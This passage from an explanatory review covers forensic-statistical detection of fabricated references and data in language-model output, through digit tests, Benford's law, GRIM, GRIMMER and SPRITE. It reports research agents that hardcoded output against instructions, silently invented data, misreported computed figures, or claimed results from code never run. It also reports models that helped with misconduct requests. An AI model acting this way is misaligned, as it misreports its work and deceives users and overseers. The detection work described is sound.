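# Detecting Fabricated References and Data in Language Model Output with Forensic Statistics

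## What counts as fabrication and how detectors are scored

Forensic statistics is a set of tests for patterns in data or reported results that genuine measurement would rarely produce. Much of it grew out of investigations into scientific fraud. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) describes two well-known cases from psychology. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn noticed abnormally small standard deviations in papers by Lawrence Sanna, and used simulations to show that Dirk Smeesters's data were very unlikely to have come from natural sampling. Journals retracted five of Sanna's papers, and Smeesters resigned.

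Large language models are now another source of false references and data. A model may cite a source that does not exist. An agent, meaning a model that runs code and uses other tools over many steps, may report a result that it never computed. Anyone who wants a fake dataset can also ask a model for one. Tests built to catch human data fraud may not catch what a language model invents. Crone and Green warn that investigators devised many of these tests for specific cases already under suspicion, so the tests may not generalise well even to other human forgers.

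### How a model arrives at a number or a reference

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit a very large body of writing. This procedure does not mark whether a string of digits is a measurement or a guess.

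A model can get a number or reference for its output in three ways. It can use memory, meaning the patterns that training left in it. It can use a retrieved source, such as a web page or database record that the system has placed in its input. Or it can write and run code and copy out the result.

Memory is the route on which invention is easiest to explain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a model as a probability distribution over plausible statements, some valid (the set V) and some false (the set E). They then use the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and false, and prove that

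error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show what the bound implies. No pattern connects a person to a date, so a model that has barely met the fact cannot sort true from false, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In May 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the three searched the web, and each produced a different title, all of them false.

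Models usually invent new false references rather than repeat ones they remember. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a published fabrication. The models' answers were not very similar to those fakes (mean title similarity was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a blacklist of known fakes would be of little use as a detector.

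Retrieval and code reduce fabrication but do not eliminate it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) quotes error rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which query a case-law database before they answer. In *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, some agents whose simulations failed filled the required output files with hardcoded values or hand-fitted curves, although the instructions forbade hardcoded output.

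Code that runs can also give a wrong answer, which is a different fault from inventing one. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that computed the water balance of large river basins and drew a polished figure. Its results were within a few per cent of the reference values, but it had left out a necessary weighting by land area without reporting this. A reader who has only the finished figure cannot see the omission, and usually cannot tell how a number was produced either.

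### Unrequested invention and requested fabrication

Unrequested invention occurs when a model makes up a reference, quotation or number although the user wanted a real one. Requested fabrication occurs when a person asks a model to produce fake data or a fake paper.

"Unrequested" means that the user did not ask for a falsehood, although they normally did ask for a reference. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put topical questions to ten models with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers given without such a request contained no formal citations. Similarly, agents may invent data when a task calls for data they do not have. In one task of *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), agents that lacked the necessary inputs completed the job with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs when the prompt discouraged giving up, and in 35 of 63 when it did not. The pressure had a much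 larger effect on disclosure, since undisclosed fabrication fell from 13 runs to 2 without it.

Language models readily fabricate on request. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested eight models on requests for various kinds of research misconduct. When asked whether the most covertly worded requests involved misconduct, the models classified 91% of them as misconduct, but they refused only about a third of the same requests when told to carry them out.

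Most studies of references examine unrequested invention. The researchers ask a model for real references and check what it returns. Most studies of fake datasets and fake papers examine requested fabrication, because a detector needs many labelled fakes and asking a model for them is the quickest way to get them. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) gave GPT-4o the abstracts of real papers on a topic and a template for a scientific article. This produced 976 usable papers whose result tables are not based on any experiment.

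Detection results for requested fabrication may not carry over to unrequested fabrication, or the reverse. Someone who requests a fake can guide the model, reject bad drafts and ask for a whole consistent table, whereas an unrequested invention may be a single figure among genuine ones. Even among requested fabrications, Huang and colleagues found tables from a simple prompt easier to detect than tables from their own paper-writing procedure. The same problem arises with references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 references for testing automatic checkers. Most of its fakes are altered real records, which rarely have more than one defect, while the hallucinated references that Kim and colleagues collected from real papers typically have several. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated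 citations in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, in which all 100 had several wrong fields. A checker's score on manufactured fakes may therefore be higher or lower than its score in use.

### Fabricated, distorted and misattributed

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. For example, one chatbot credited Kalai with a 2005 Harvard dissertation called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", which Kalai never wrote.

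A distorted reference cites a real work with the wrong title, author, venue, year or identifier. Topaz and colleagues report that a model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the database identifier of a paper on orthodontics. More often, the models gave the correct first author and invented the coauthors.

A misattributed number comes from a real computation, but the text attaches it to the wrong experiment, metric or run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers written by AI agents. One gave 0.1000 as the result for one encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The closest match is a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the number did not come from the source the sentence described. In other cases, no computation produced the reported number. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*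 (2026) describes an agent that reported the energy use of a slimmed-down neural network as about 596 picojoules, although its results file has 1191.4. The agent had halved the figure in its prose, based on an assumption that its code never tested.

These definitions don't settle every case. Kalai did write a dissertation, so one could also call the chatbot's answer a real work with the wrong title, year and university. Topaz and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with a mechanical rule that counts a reference as fabricated if its title matches nothing in four bibliographic indexes. Kim and colleagues report that conferences have not agreed on what a hallucinated citation is, and that a different checker ranks first if real works with wrong details no longer count as hallucinations. Detection rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same definition.

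None of these labels implies intent. For human researchers, fabrication is an accusation. Crone and Green define it as an intentional attempt to create false data. An older text of the US Public Health Service regulation on misconduct defines it as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, allows a finding of misconduct only where someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. For a model's output, fabrication means only that the item has no source or computation behind it. The reason models produce such items is disputed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* contrasts the usual account, that the model lacks the reference and generates a plausible substitute, with a rival one, that training has rewarded answers that look supported. Neither account requires a wish to deceive,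 and both could explain the same fake reference. We also can't tell from a fake reference whether the person using the model asked for it or believed it was real.

### Why invented data should leave traces

The process that produces genuine data constrains them. Suppose a clinic measures the blood pressure of 40 patients on two visits with an automatic monitor. The readings are whole numbers, so the mean for each visit must be a multiple of 0.025. The last digits should be spread roughly evenly from 0 to 9. The upper and lower readings tend to rise together, and patients with high pressure on the first visit tend to have it on the second. If the clinic splits the patients at random, the spread of the readings will differ a little between the groups. These patterns arise in genuine data without anyone planning them, but a forger has to reproduce them all at once, because an investigator needs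 to find only one that is missing.

How many constraints a fake preserves depends on how the forger makes it. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) compared three methods of faking a table of gene copy numbers from tumours. Samples made with a random number generator lay far from the real ones on a plot of the data's main directions of variation. Samples made by redrawing real values, or by imputation (filling in missing entries), clustered tightly with the real ones. A fake can also pass one test and fail another. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) had people fabricate raw data for a classic psychology experiment. Tests of the relationships between variables separated the fakes from genuine data well, but tests of the digits did no better than chance.

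It is hard to predict which constraints a language model's fabricated data will violate. Many of the classic tests exploit people's poor intuitions about chance. A model's probabilities reflect an enormous quantity of text, including genuine tables, so it may reproduce regularities that people forget, such as the digit frequencies of Benford's law, and miss others that a working scientist would never get wrong. Huang and colleagues predict that the numbers will be the weak point of a fake table of results, because headers, row labels and benchmark names are easy to copy from the literature, while uneven gains and incidental arithmetic relations come from actual measurement.

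A broken constraint is evidence of a problem, but not proof. The Embassy of Good Science's online guide, *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, overstates what last digits can show when it says, "If the distribution of numbers is not uniform, the numbers are falsified". A nurse who rounds every blood pressure reading to the nearest ten produces honest data in which every last digit is zero. Crone and Green take the safer view that an anomaly shows only that there might be misconduct.

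All these tests use only the output, as does the classifier that Naser trained to recognise invented references from their wording. Other checks need an outside record, which is a bibliographic database for a reference or the agent's own result files for a number. They try to establish provenance, the recorded chain from a reported number or statement back to the run or document it came from. An output-only test works on any document, including one whose authors have kept or shared nothing, but passing is weak evidence that the content is real, since a good enough fake satisfies every constraint. An outside record can settle whether a reference or number is real if the record is complete, but often it is not. Naser used web search to recheck 75 references that a search of three databases had classed as hallucinated, and found that 8 were real. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label a number that is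 missing from an agent's files "not found" rather than fabricated, because the agent may have computed it and never saved it.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a checker examines 100 references, 10 of them fabricated, with the following result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose a test checks 100 items, 10 of them fabricated, and flags 8 of the fabricated items and 9 of the 90 genuine ones. The detection rate is the share of fabricated items that the test flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags, here 10%. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are fabricated, also 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are fabricated, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. More than half of the flagged items are therefore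 genuine, even though the test classifies 89 of the 100 items correctly.

A detection rate is useful only alongside the false positive rate. Kim and colleagues tested several small open-weight models as checkers and found that some flagged more than 95% of all references. Such a checker catches nearly every fake, but its flags don't help the user distinguish fakes from real references. Neither rate depends on how common fakes are, so both can be compared across test sets with different proportions of fakes. The positive predictive value, however, drops as fakes become rarer.

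Many tests return a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 10 fabricated and 90 genuine references above form 900 pairs; if the fake has the higher score in 810 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.9. Huang and colleagues showed three doctoral students in computer science 25 invented and 25 real result tables, without the surrounding papers, and the students' judgements had an AUROC of 0.66. The group was very small, but the result suggests that trained readers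 judging by eye do only somewhat better than chance. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so even a test with an excellent AUROC can produce mostly false alarms where fakes are rare.

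## Digit frequencies in genuine and invented numbers

The simplest forensic tests count digits. Some compare how often each first digit appears in a dataset with the frequencies predicted by Benford's law, and others check whether the digits 0 to 9 appear about equally often in the last place. Both depend on how genuine measurements arise, so an investigator can apply them without knowing who or what produced the numbers.

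### Benford's law

In many large collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 far more often than it is 9. As Crone and Green recount, the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in printed tables of logarithms, and the physicist Frank Benford later confirmed it on 20,229 values, including river lengths, populations and death rates. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as

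P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d).

For d = 1 this is 30.1%, and for d = 9 it is 4.6%.

*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* uses steady growth to explain the law. A town of 1,000 people that grows by 7% a year takes just over ten years to reach 2,000, and until then its population begins with 1. It takes only about a year and a half to grow from 9,000 to 10,000. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 34 years, and the first digit is 1 for 30.1% of that time. The same pattern then repeats from 10,000 to 100,000.

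The same reasoning works for data that do not grow. On a logarithmic scale, every power of ten takes up the same length, and numbers that begin with d occupy a fraction log10(d + 1) − log10(d) = log10(1 + 1/d) of that length. If values range smoothly over several powers of ten, the share that begins with d roughly matches this fraction. Changing units, say from miles to kilometres, only shifts all the values along the scale by the same distance. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law* (Eckhartt and Ruxton, 2023) also cites a mathematical proof that numbers drawn at random from a random mixture of distributions follow the law.

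Digits after the first also have expected frequencies. The chance that the second digit is d is the sum of log10(1 + 1/(10k + d)) for k from 1 to 9, where k is the first digit. In later positions, the frequencies quickly approach 10% for each digit.

| Digit | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 30.1 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
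| 3 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |

Data in a narrow range do not follow the law. Nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1. If the accuracies in a table of machine-learning results all lie between 70% and 95%, none begins with 1. Answers on a scale from 1 to 7 never begin with 8 or 9. Eckhartt and Ruxton also rule out numbers that people assign, such as participant identifiers, and data with a normal (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution. Sometimes the range constrains only the first digit. The FTSE 100 share index had never passed 8,000 when they wrote, but its later digits followed the law reasonably closely.

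Crone and Green list exponentially distributed data as unsuitable for testing against Benford's law, while Eckhartt and Ruxton list them as suitable. Such data follow the law only approximately. If waiting times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, about 33% of them begin with 1, compared with 30.1% under the law. A few hundred values would probably not reveal that gap, but several thousand would. Crone and Green conclude that the law has little use in psychology, where data rarely meet its conditions. Many clinical measurements, such as body temperature and blood pressure, also fail to meet them.

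### The last-digit test

Last digits are useful for narrow-range data, where Benford's law doesn't apply. An honest experimenter has no reason to prefer a count of 1,482 to one of 1,487, and if counts typically vary by 50 or more between samples, that range includes each final digit several times, so all ten are about equally likely.

The last digits of genuine data are not always uniform. A weighing scale that reads in steps of 0.2 kg gives only even last digits. Spreadsheets often drop trailing zeros, turning 2.50 into 2.5, which removes zeros from the end of genuine data. In numbers with only one or two digits, the last digit may still depend on the size of the quantity. In *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, Pitt and Hill (2013) therefore advise investigators to justify the expectation of uniformity before they test it. They can derive it from a probability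 model, simulate the experiment, or look at undisputed data from the same procedure.

The usual test is chi-square. The investigator computes (O − E)²/E for each digit, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count, and adds up the results. With 200 numbers, each last digit should occur about 20 times.

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
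| Observed | 11 | 18 | 22 | 27 | 19 | 12 | 20 | 31 | 23 | 17 |
| (O − E)²/E | 4.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.45 | 0.05 | 3.20 | 0.00 | 6.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The total is 17.1. The test has 9 degrees of freedom because the counts must add up to 200, so any nine of them determine the tenth. With uniform digits, the total exceeds 16.92 in 5% of samples and 21.67 in 1%. This dataset therefore fails at the 5% threshold, mostly because it has too many 7s and too few 0s and 5s, but it passes at 1%. A journal that screened 1,000 honest datasets at the 5% threshold would flag about 50 of them.

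### How people invent digits

The last-digit test catches forgers only if they are bad at imitating chance. According to The Embassy of Good Science, a 1995 study by Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman found that most people cannot produce random digits when they fabricate data. People also favour particular numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) describes work by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across these answers and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people want their answer to look spontaneous, so they avoid the ends of the range, the midpoint and the even numbers.

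The evidence on first digits is more mixed. Crone and Green describe early experiments in which Benford's law did not expose meaningless numbers that people had made up. It did expose invented numbers that had a meaning, such as regression coefficients. Eckhartt and Ruxton cite the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's suggestion that forgers get the first digits about right by intuition but neglect the second digits. A forger who knows the law can also make up numbers that follow it. *Double-Crossing Benford's Law* (2021) demonstrates this with fake accounting entries that pass three versions of the test.

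Eckhartt and Ruxton applied Benford's law to data from two animal behaviour papers that a publisher had retracted over suspected fabrication, and to data from three similar papers that nobody had questioned. The first digits of the retracted datasets gave chi-square values of 251 and 297, against a 5% threshold of 15.5. The unquestioned datasets gave 18.9, 8.4 and 9.1, so one of the three also failed. The retracted datasets were much larger, which inflates chi-square, but size does not explain the whole gap. With the same deviations but only 164 values each, the size of the unquestioned dataset that failed, they would still give about 39 and 34.

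Their results also show that detection depends on the choice of test. One alternative compares the mean first digit with the 3.44 that Benford's law implies, and flags the data only if the mean is too high. That makes sense if forgers spread their first digits evenly, which would give a mean of 5. Both retracted datasets had means below 3.44, so this one-sided test missed them.

### Last digits and triplicates in one laboratory

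Pitt and Hill applied digit tests to several hundred experiments from a radiation biology laboratory where one of them had been a member. They had concerns about one research teaching specialist, who exposed hamster cells to radioactive isotopes, counted the cells electronically with a Coulter counter, grew the survivors in dishes and counted the resulting colonies by hand. Nine colleagues had followed the same or similar procedures, and their notebooks served as controls.

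If the last digits of the specialist's 5,155 Coulter counts were evenly spread, each digit would appear about 516 times, but 2 appeared 730 times and 4 only 335 times. Chi-square was 456 for these counts and 16.0, just under the 5% significance threshold, for the colleagues' 2,942 counts. For the hand-counted colonies, chi-square was 200.7 for the specialist and 1.65 for the colleagues. The last two digits of a Coulter count should match, as in 1,477, about 10% of the time. They matched in 12.3% of the specialist's counts and 9.9% of the colleagues'.

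The strongest evidence came from triplicates. The laboratory prepared three dishes for each treatment and used the mean of the three colony counts in its analysis. Someone who wants a particular mean can record it as one of the counts, then add and subtract roughly the same amount to get the other two. One row of the specialist's notebook has counts of 93, 100 and 86, with a mean of 93. Genuine triplicates sometimes contain their own mean too, so Pitt and Hill calculated how often to expect this. They treated the three counts as independent draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, and found that the probability depends on the size of the counts but never exceeds 0.42.

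The model predicts that about 220 of the specialist's 1,343 complete colony triplicates contain their own rounded mean, but 690 do. For the colleagues' 572 triplicates, which serve as controls, it predicts 108, and the actual count is 109. This close agreement matters as much as the specialist's excess because it shows that the model suits the experiment.

Pitt and Hill concluded that the specialist's data were not genuine. This was their own judgement, not the finding of an official inquiry, and they had noticed the odd patterns in some of the data before they tested all of it. They acknowledge that few of the colleagues' experiments took place at the same time as the specialist's. Still, the colleagues read the same counter by the same method, so an instrument fault is an unlikely explanation. Uneven last digits alone would show only that something was wrong with the record, but the triplicates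 also point to a specific and convenient way of producing a desired result.

### Number preferences of language models

Language models also overuse certain numbers, often much more than people do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It gave 42 in 78% of them. For integers from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97%. When they told the model not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Decimals between 0 and 1 were less repetitive but bunched in the middle. All 200 lay between 0.27 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform distribution.

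Jang and colleagues repeated the request with five other models. The table gives the results for integers from 1 to 100, again with 200 calls each.

| Model | Most frequent answer | Share of calls | Different integers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
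| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to chance, though 200 uniform draws would produce about 87 different integers. A detector that looked for 42s would miss most of these models. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 calls to six models in seven languages and found that the distribution of answers changed with both the model and the language of the request.

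One of those models, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In more than 60% of the samples, this reasoning included a Python function for drawing the number. The model could not run code, but in many cases it went on to report a result from the function. This is a small example of unrequested invention, since the model gave a false account of where the number came from.

Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities before the software picks from them, may not solve the problem. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time, the model's probabilities favoured A by more than two million to one. A temperature of about 17 would bring those odds down to 70 to 30, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

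### What instruction tuning changes

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it on instructions and feedback so that it responds helpfully to requests. Ansari compared base and tuned versions of the same models to see which stage creates the number preferences.

Earlier studies had counted sampled answers, but Ansari calculated the probabilities directly. The probability of 17 is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model then stops. The stopping probability is needed because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Ansari measured the resulting distribution's total variation distance from uniform, the share of probability that would have to move to make every integer equally likely.

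In all 15 pairs with usable answers from both versions, the tuned model was further from uniform than the base model. For integers from 1 to 30, the distance from uniform for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, rose from 0.135 in the base version to 0.966 in the tuned version, almost the maximum possible. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on 17.

The tuned models avoided the same set of numbers, but tuning did not give them a common favourite. The probability of 17, for example, rose in ten pairs and fell in five. For integers from 1 to 100, the typical base model chose multiples of ten (excluding 100) at 92% of their fair share, while the typical tuned model almost never chose them. Other multiples of five fell from 110% of their fair share to 16%. Base models chose 1 and 100 less than half as often as a typical number in between, and tuned models almost never chose them. Most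 tuned models also preferred odd numbers, a tendency that was slight in base models.

Jang and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo 2, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Its average distance from the requested distributions grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages of tuning. Further training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect in another model family, Qwen2.5. Both studies compared base and tuned versions only for fairly small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters. The larger models in the table above have the same kind of preferences, but without their base versions we can't measure how much tuning contributed to them.

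If these habits carried over to invented measurements, they would affect last digits, because multiples of ten end in 0. A sample of 200 integers that roughly matched the tuned models' avoidance would have no final 0s, three final 5s and an even spread of the other digits. Its chi-square would be about 43, far above the 1% threshold. Human rounding instead produces too many 0s and 5s. However, Ansari asked for random integers, and a request for plausible patient weights may bring out different preferences.

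### Benford's law in training text

Tuning can give models digit preferences, and training text may do so too. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that the digit frequencies in a 22-terabyte collection of training text closely matched Benford's law. They then gave six open-weight models arithmetic problems whose correct answers, taken together, contained each digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1s often made up more than 12% of the digits, where 10% would be correct. The skew was stronger still at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, which suggests that the models default to common digits when they cannot compute the right one.

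Shao and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and they recorded which digit each layer favoured. The preference for small digits emerged mainly in the last layers. There they examined individual neurons, units that each make some tokens more likely and others less likely. The neurons' combined preferences had a correlation of 0.95 with the digit frequencies in the training text, although that correlation is based on at most ten data points, one for each digit.

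To test cause and effect, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1. On one task, this cut the share of 1s in Mistral 7B's answers from 21.6% to 10.7%. Some wrong answers became right, and the researchers take this as evidence that the bias causes errors, but some correct answers also became wrong. On linear equations, the intervention corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers but raised overall accuracy by only 0.68 percentage points, so it must have spoiled more than 4% of them. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons produce surplus 1s, but weaker evidence that they explain the mistakes. It also does not prove that the training text created the bias. Shao and colleagues say that proving this would require controlled changes to the training itself.

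The experiments also cover digits anywhere in an answer, whereas Benford's law is most distinctive for first digits. A model that has learned from numbers with Benford-like frequencies might still reproduce those frequencies in invented river lengths or company revenues. Such data could pass a first-digit test but have suspicious last digits or nonsensical relationships between columns.

### From single answers to invented datasets

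That prediction is an inference, because none of these studies applied Benford's law or a last-digit test to a dataset that a model had made up. Shao and colleagues tested arithmetic, while Jang and colleagues, Ansari, and Coronado-Blázquez asked for random choices. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports repetitive last digits among the flaws in clinical trial data fabricated with GPT-4o. For first digits in model-made datasets, the evidence is still indirect and comes from the skew in training text and in arithmetic answers.

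Favourite numbers may not show up strongly in datasets, because someone who wants fake data will usually ask for many rows at once, and models behave differently when they write a list. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 values in a single response, each chosen from two to five options. The lists matched the requested frequencies almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.03, against 0.52 when the model gave one value per call. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhao and colleagues, who found that numbers from separate requests passed fewer distributional tests than numbers from a single response.

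The lists were still not random. GPT-4o put the values in nearly the same order every time, and its simulated coin flips alternated between heads and tails too regularly. If this holds for larger datasets, a test that only counts digits could miss a fake column that a test of the order would catch. Some differences between models probably persist in lists too. *One Sequence Is Enough* describes lm-detector, a tool that tries to identify a model from a sequence of integers, partly from their last digits. None of this applies if the model writes code that draws the data from a random number generator, because the digits then come from the generator.

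### Why digit tests need many numbers

A digit test needs many numbers to detect a preference for certain digits. If the worked example had 20 last digits instead of 200, in the same proportions, chi-square would be 1.71 instead of 17.1, which is far too low to be suspicious. A common rule of thumb also requires an expected count of at least five for each digit, which means at least 50 numbers.

Weak digit preferences take far more numbers to detect. An investigator would need about 180 numbers to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% threshold, a forger whose long-run habits matched the worked example, and about 730 if the habits were half as strong. For tests of Benford's law, Eckhartt and Ruxton suggest at least 200 values, and Crone and Green at least 250. Eckhartt and Ruxton also warn that above about 3,000 values the tests increasingly reject data that differ only trivially from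 the law, and genuine data rarely follow it exactly.

A single number provides almost no evidence of fabrication. In the worked example, 15.5% of the invented numbers end in 7, compared with 10% of genuine ones. If a forger with this preference invented 10% of the figures in some set of papers, finding that one figure ends in 7 would raise the probability that it is fake from 10% to about 15%. GPT-4o's preference for 42 is also little help, because a real experiment can produce 42 and a fake result is seldom an answer to a request for a random integer. The agent that reported half the energy use in its results file produced no unusual digits.

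## Arithmetic checks on reported results

A digit test needs dozens or hundreds of numbers, but an arithmetic check can reject a single number. It relies on the fixed arithmetic relations between published results. For example, a mean is a total divided by the number of people, so an investigator who knows how many people took part can work out which means are possible. These checks need only the published paper, not the raw data.

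### Impossible means

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, checks whether a reported mean is possible for whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave a mean answer of 5.19. Their answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so either the mean or something else in the description must be wrong.

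The test becomes weaker as the sample grows because possible means lie 1/N apart, where N is the number of people. For 28 people, the gap is about 0.036, and only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values can occur. With 100 people or more, the gap is at most 0.01, and every two-decimal value can occur. Reporting more decimals partly offsets this. The table shows the share of values that pass, which is also the chance that an invented mean passes if its decimals are arbitrary.

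| People | Mean to one decimal | Mean to two decimals | Mean to three decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 28 | 100% | 28% | 2.8% |
| 80 | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Checking several means is a stronger test than checking one. Ten invented two-decimal means, each from a sample of 28 people, would all pass about three times in a million. With samples of 80, all ten would pass about 11% of the time.

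GRIM also requires knowing exactly what the researchers averaged. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, 5.19 becomes possible, because 140/27 rounds to it. It is also possible if each person's score is the average of three questions, since the total then covers 84 answers and 436/84 rounds to 5.19. With eight people, 41/8 is exactly 5.125, which some software rounds to 5.13 and some to 5.12, so a careful tester accepts both. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) illustrates common misuses with examples from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers.

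Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised the test, found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could apply it to.

### Standard deviations and reconstructed datasets

GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations. If every answer is a whole number, the sum of the squared answers is also a whole number, and the investigator can recover it from the reported figures:

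sum of squares = (N − 1) × SD² + total²/N.

The documentation for *grimmer_map*, a function that runs the test on many cases at once, lists three conditions. The sum of squares must be a whole number, the standard deviation recomputed from it must match the reported one, and the sum of squares and the total must be both even or both odd. The third condition holds because squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even.

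If 28 people's answers have a mean of 5.18, the answers total 145. Because the paper rounds the standard deviation, each reported deviation allows a small range for the sum of squares.

| Reported SD | Range for the sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 796.17 to 796.87 | Impossible: no whole number in the range |
| 1.31 | 796.87 to 797.58 | Possible: 797 |
| 1.32 | 797.58 to 798.29 | Impossible: 798 is even and 145 is odd |
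| 1.33 | 798.29 to 799.01 | Possible: 799 |

For this sample, about a third of standard deviations near 1.3, reported to two decimals, pass. An invented mean and standard deviation with arbitrary decimals would therefore both pass about one time in ten.

SPRITE, or Sample Parameter Reconstruction via Iterative Techniques, tries to reconstruct the individual answers. The program starts with any 28 answers between 1 and 7 that total 145. It then picks two answers, raises one by a point and lowers the other by the same amount. This leaves the mean unchanged, but the standard deviation grows if the two answers move apart and shrinks if they move together. The program repeats this step until the standard deviation matches the reported one, then starts again from different answers to find other sets that fit.

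A random search for datasets that match a reported mean and standard deviation can take into account the limits of the scale, which GRIM and GRIMMER ignore. A mean of 5.18 with a standard deviation of 2.80 passes both of those tests, but no 28 answers from 1 to 7 can produce it. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 2.75, which comes from nineteen 7s, eight 1s and one 4. A reported value of 2.75 would therefore be possible, but only if 27 of the 28 people chose an end of the scale. An investigator must judge whether that is credible for the question the researchers asked. Because the search is random, failing to find a dataset is not quite proof that none exists.

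### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When a paper reports a p-value with its test statistic and degrees of freedom (which normally depend on the sample size or the number of groups), a reader can recompute the p-value from the other two.

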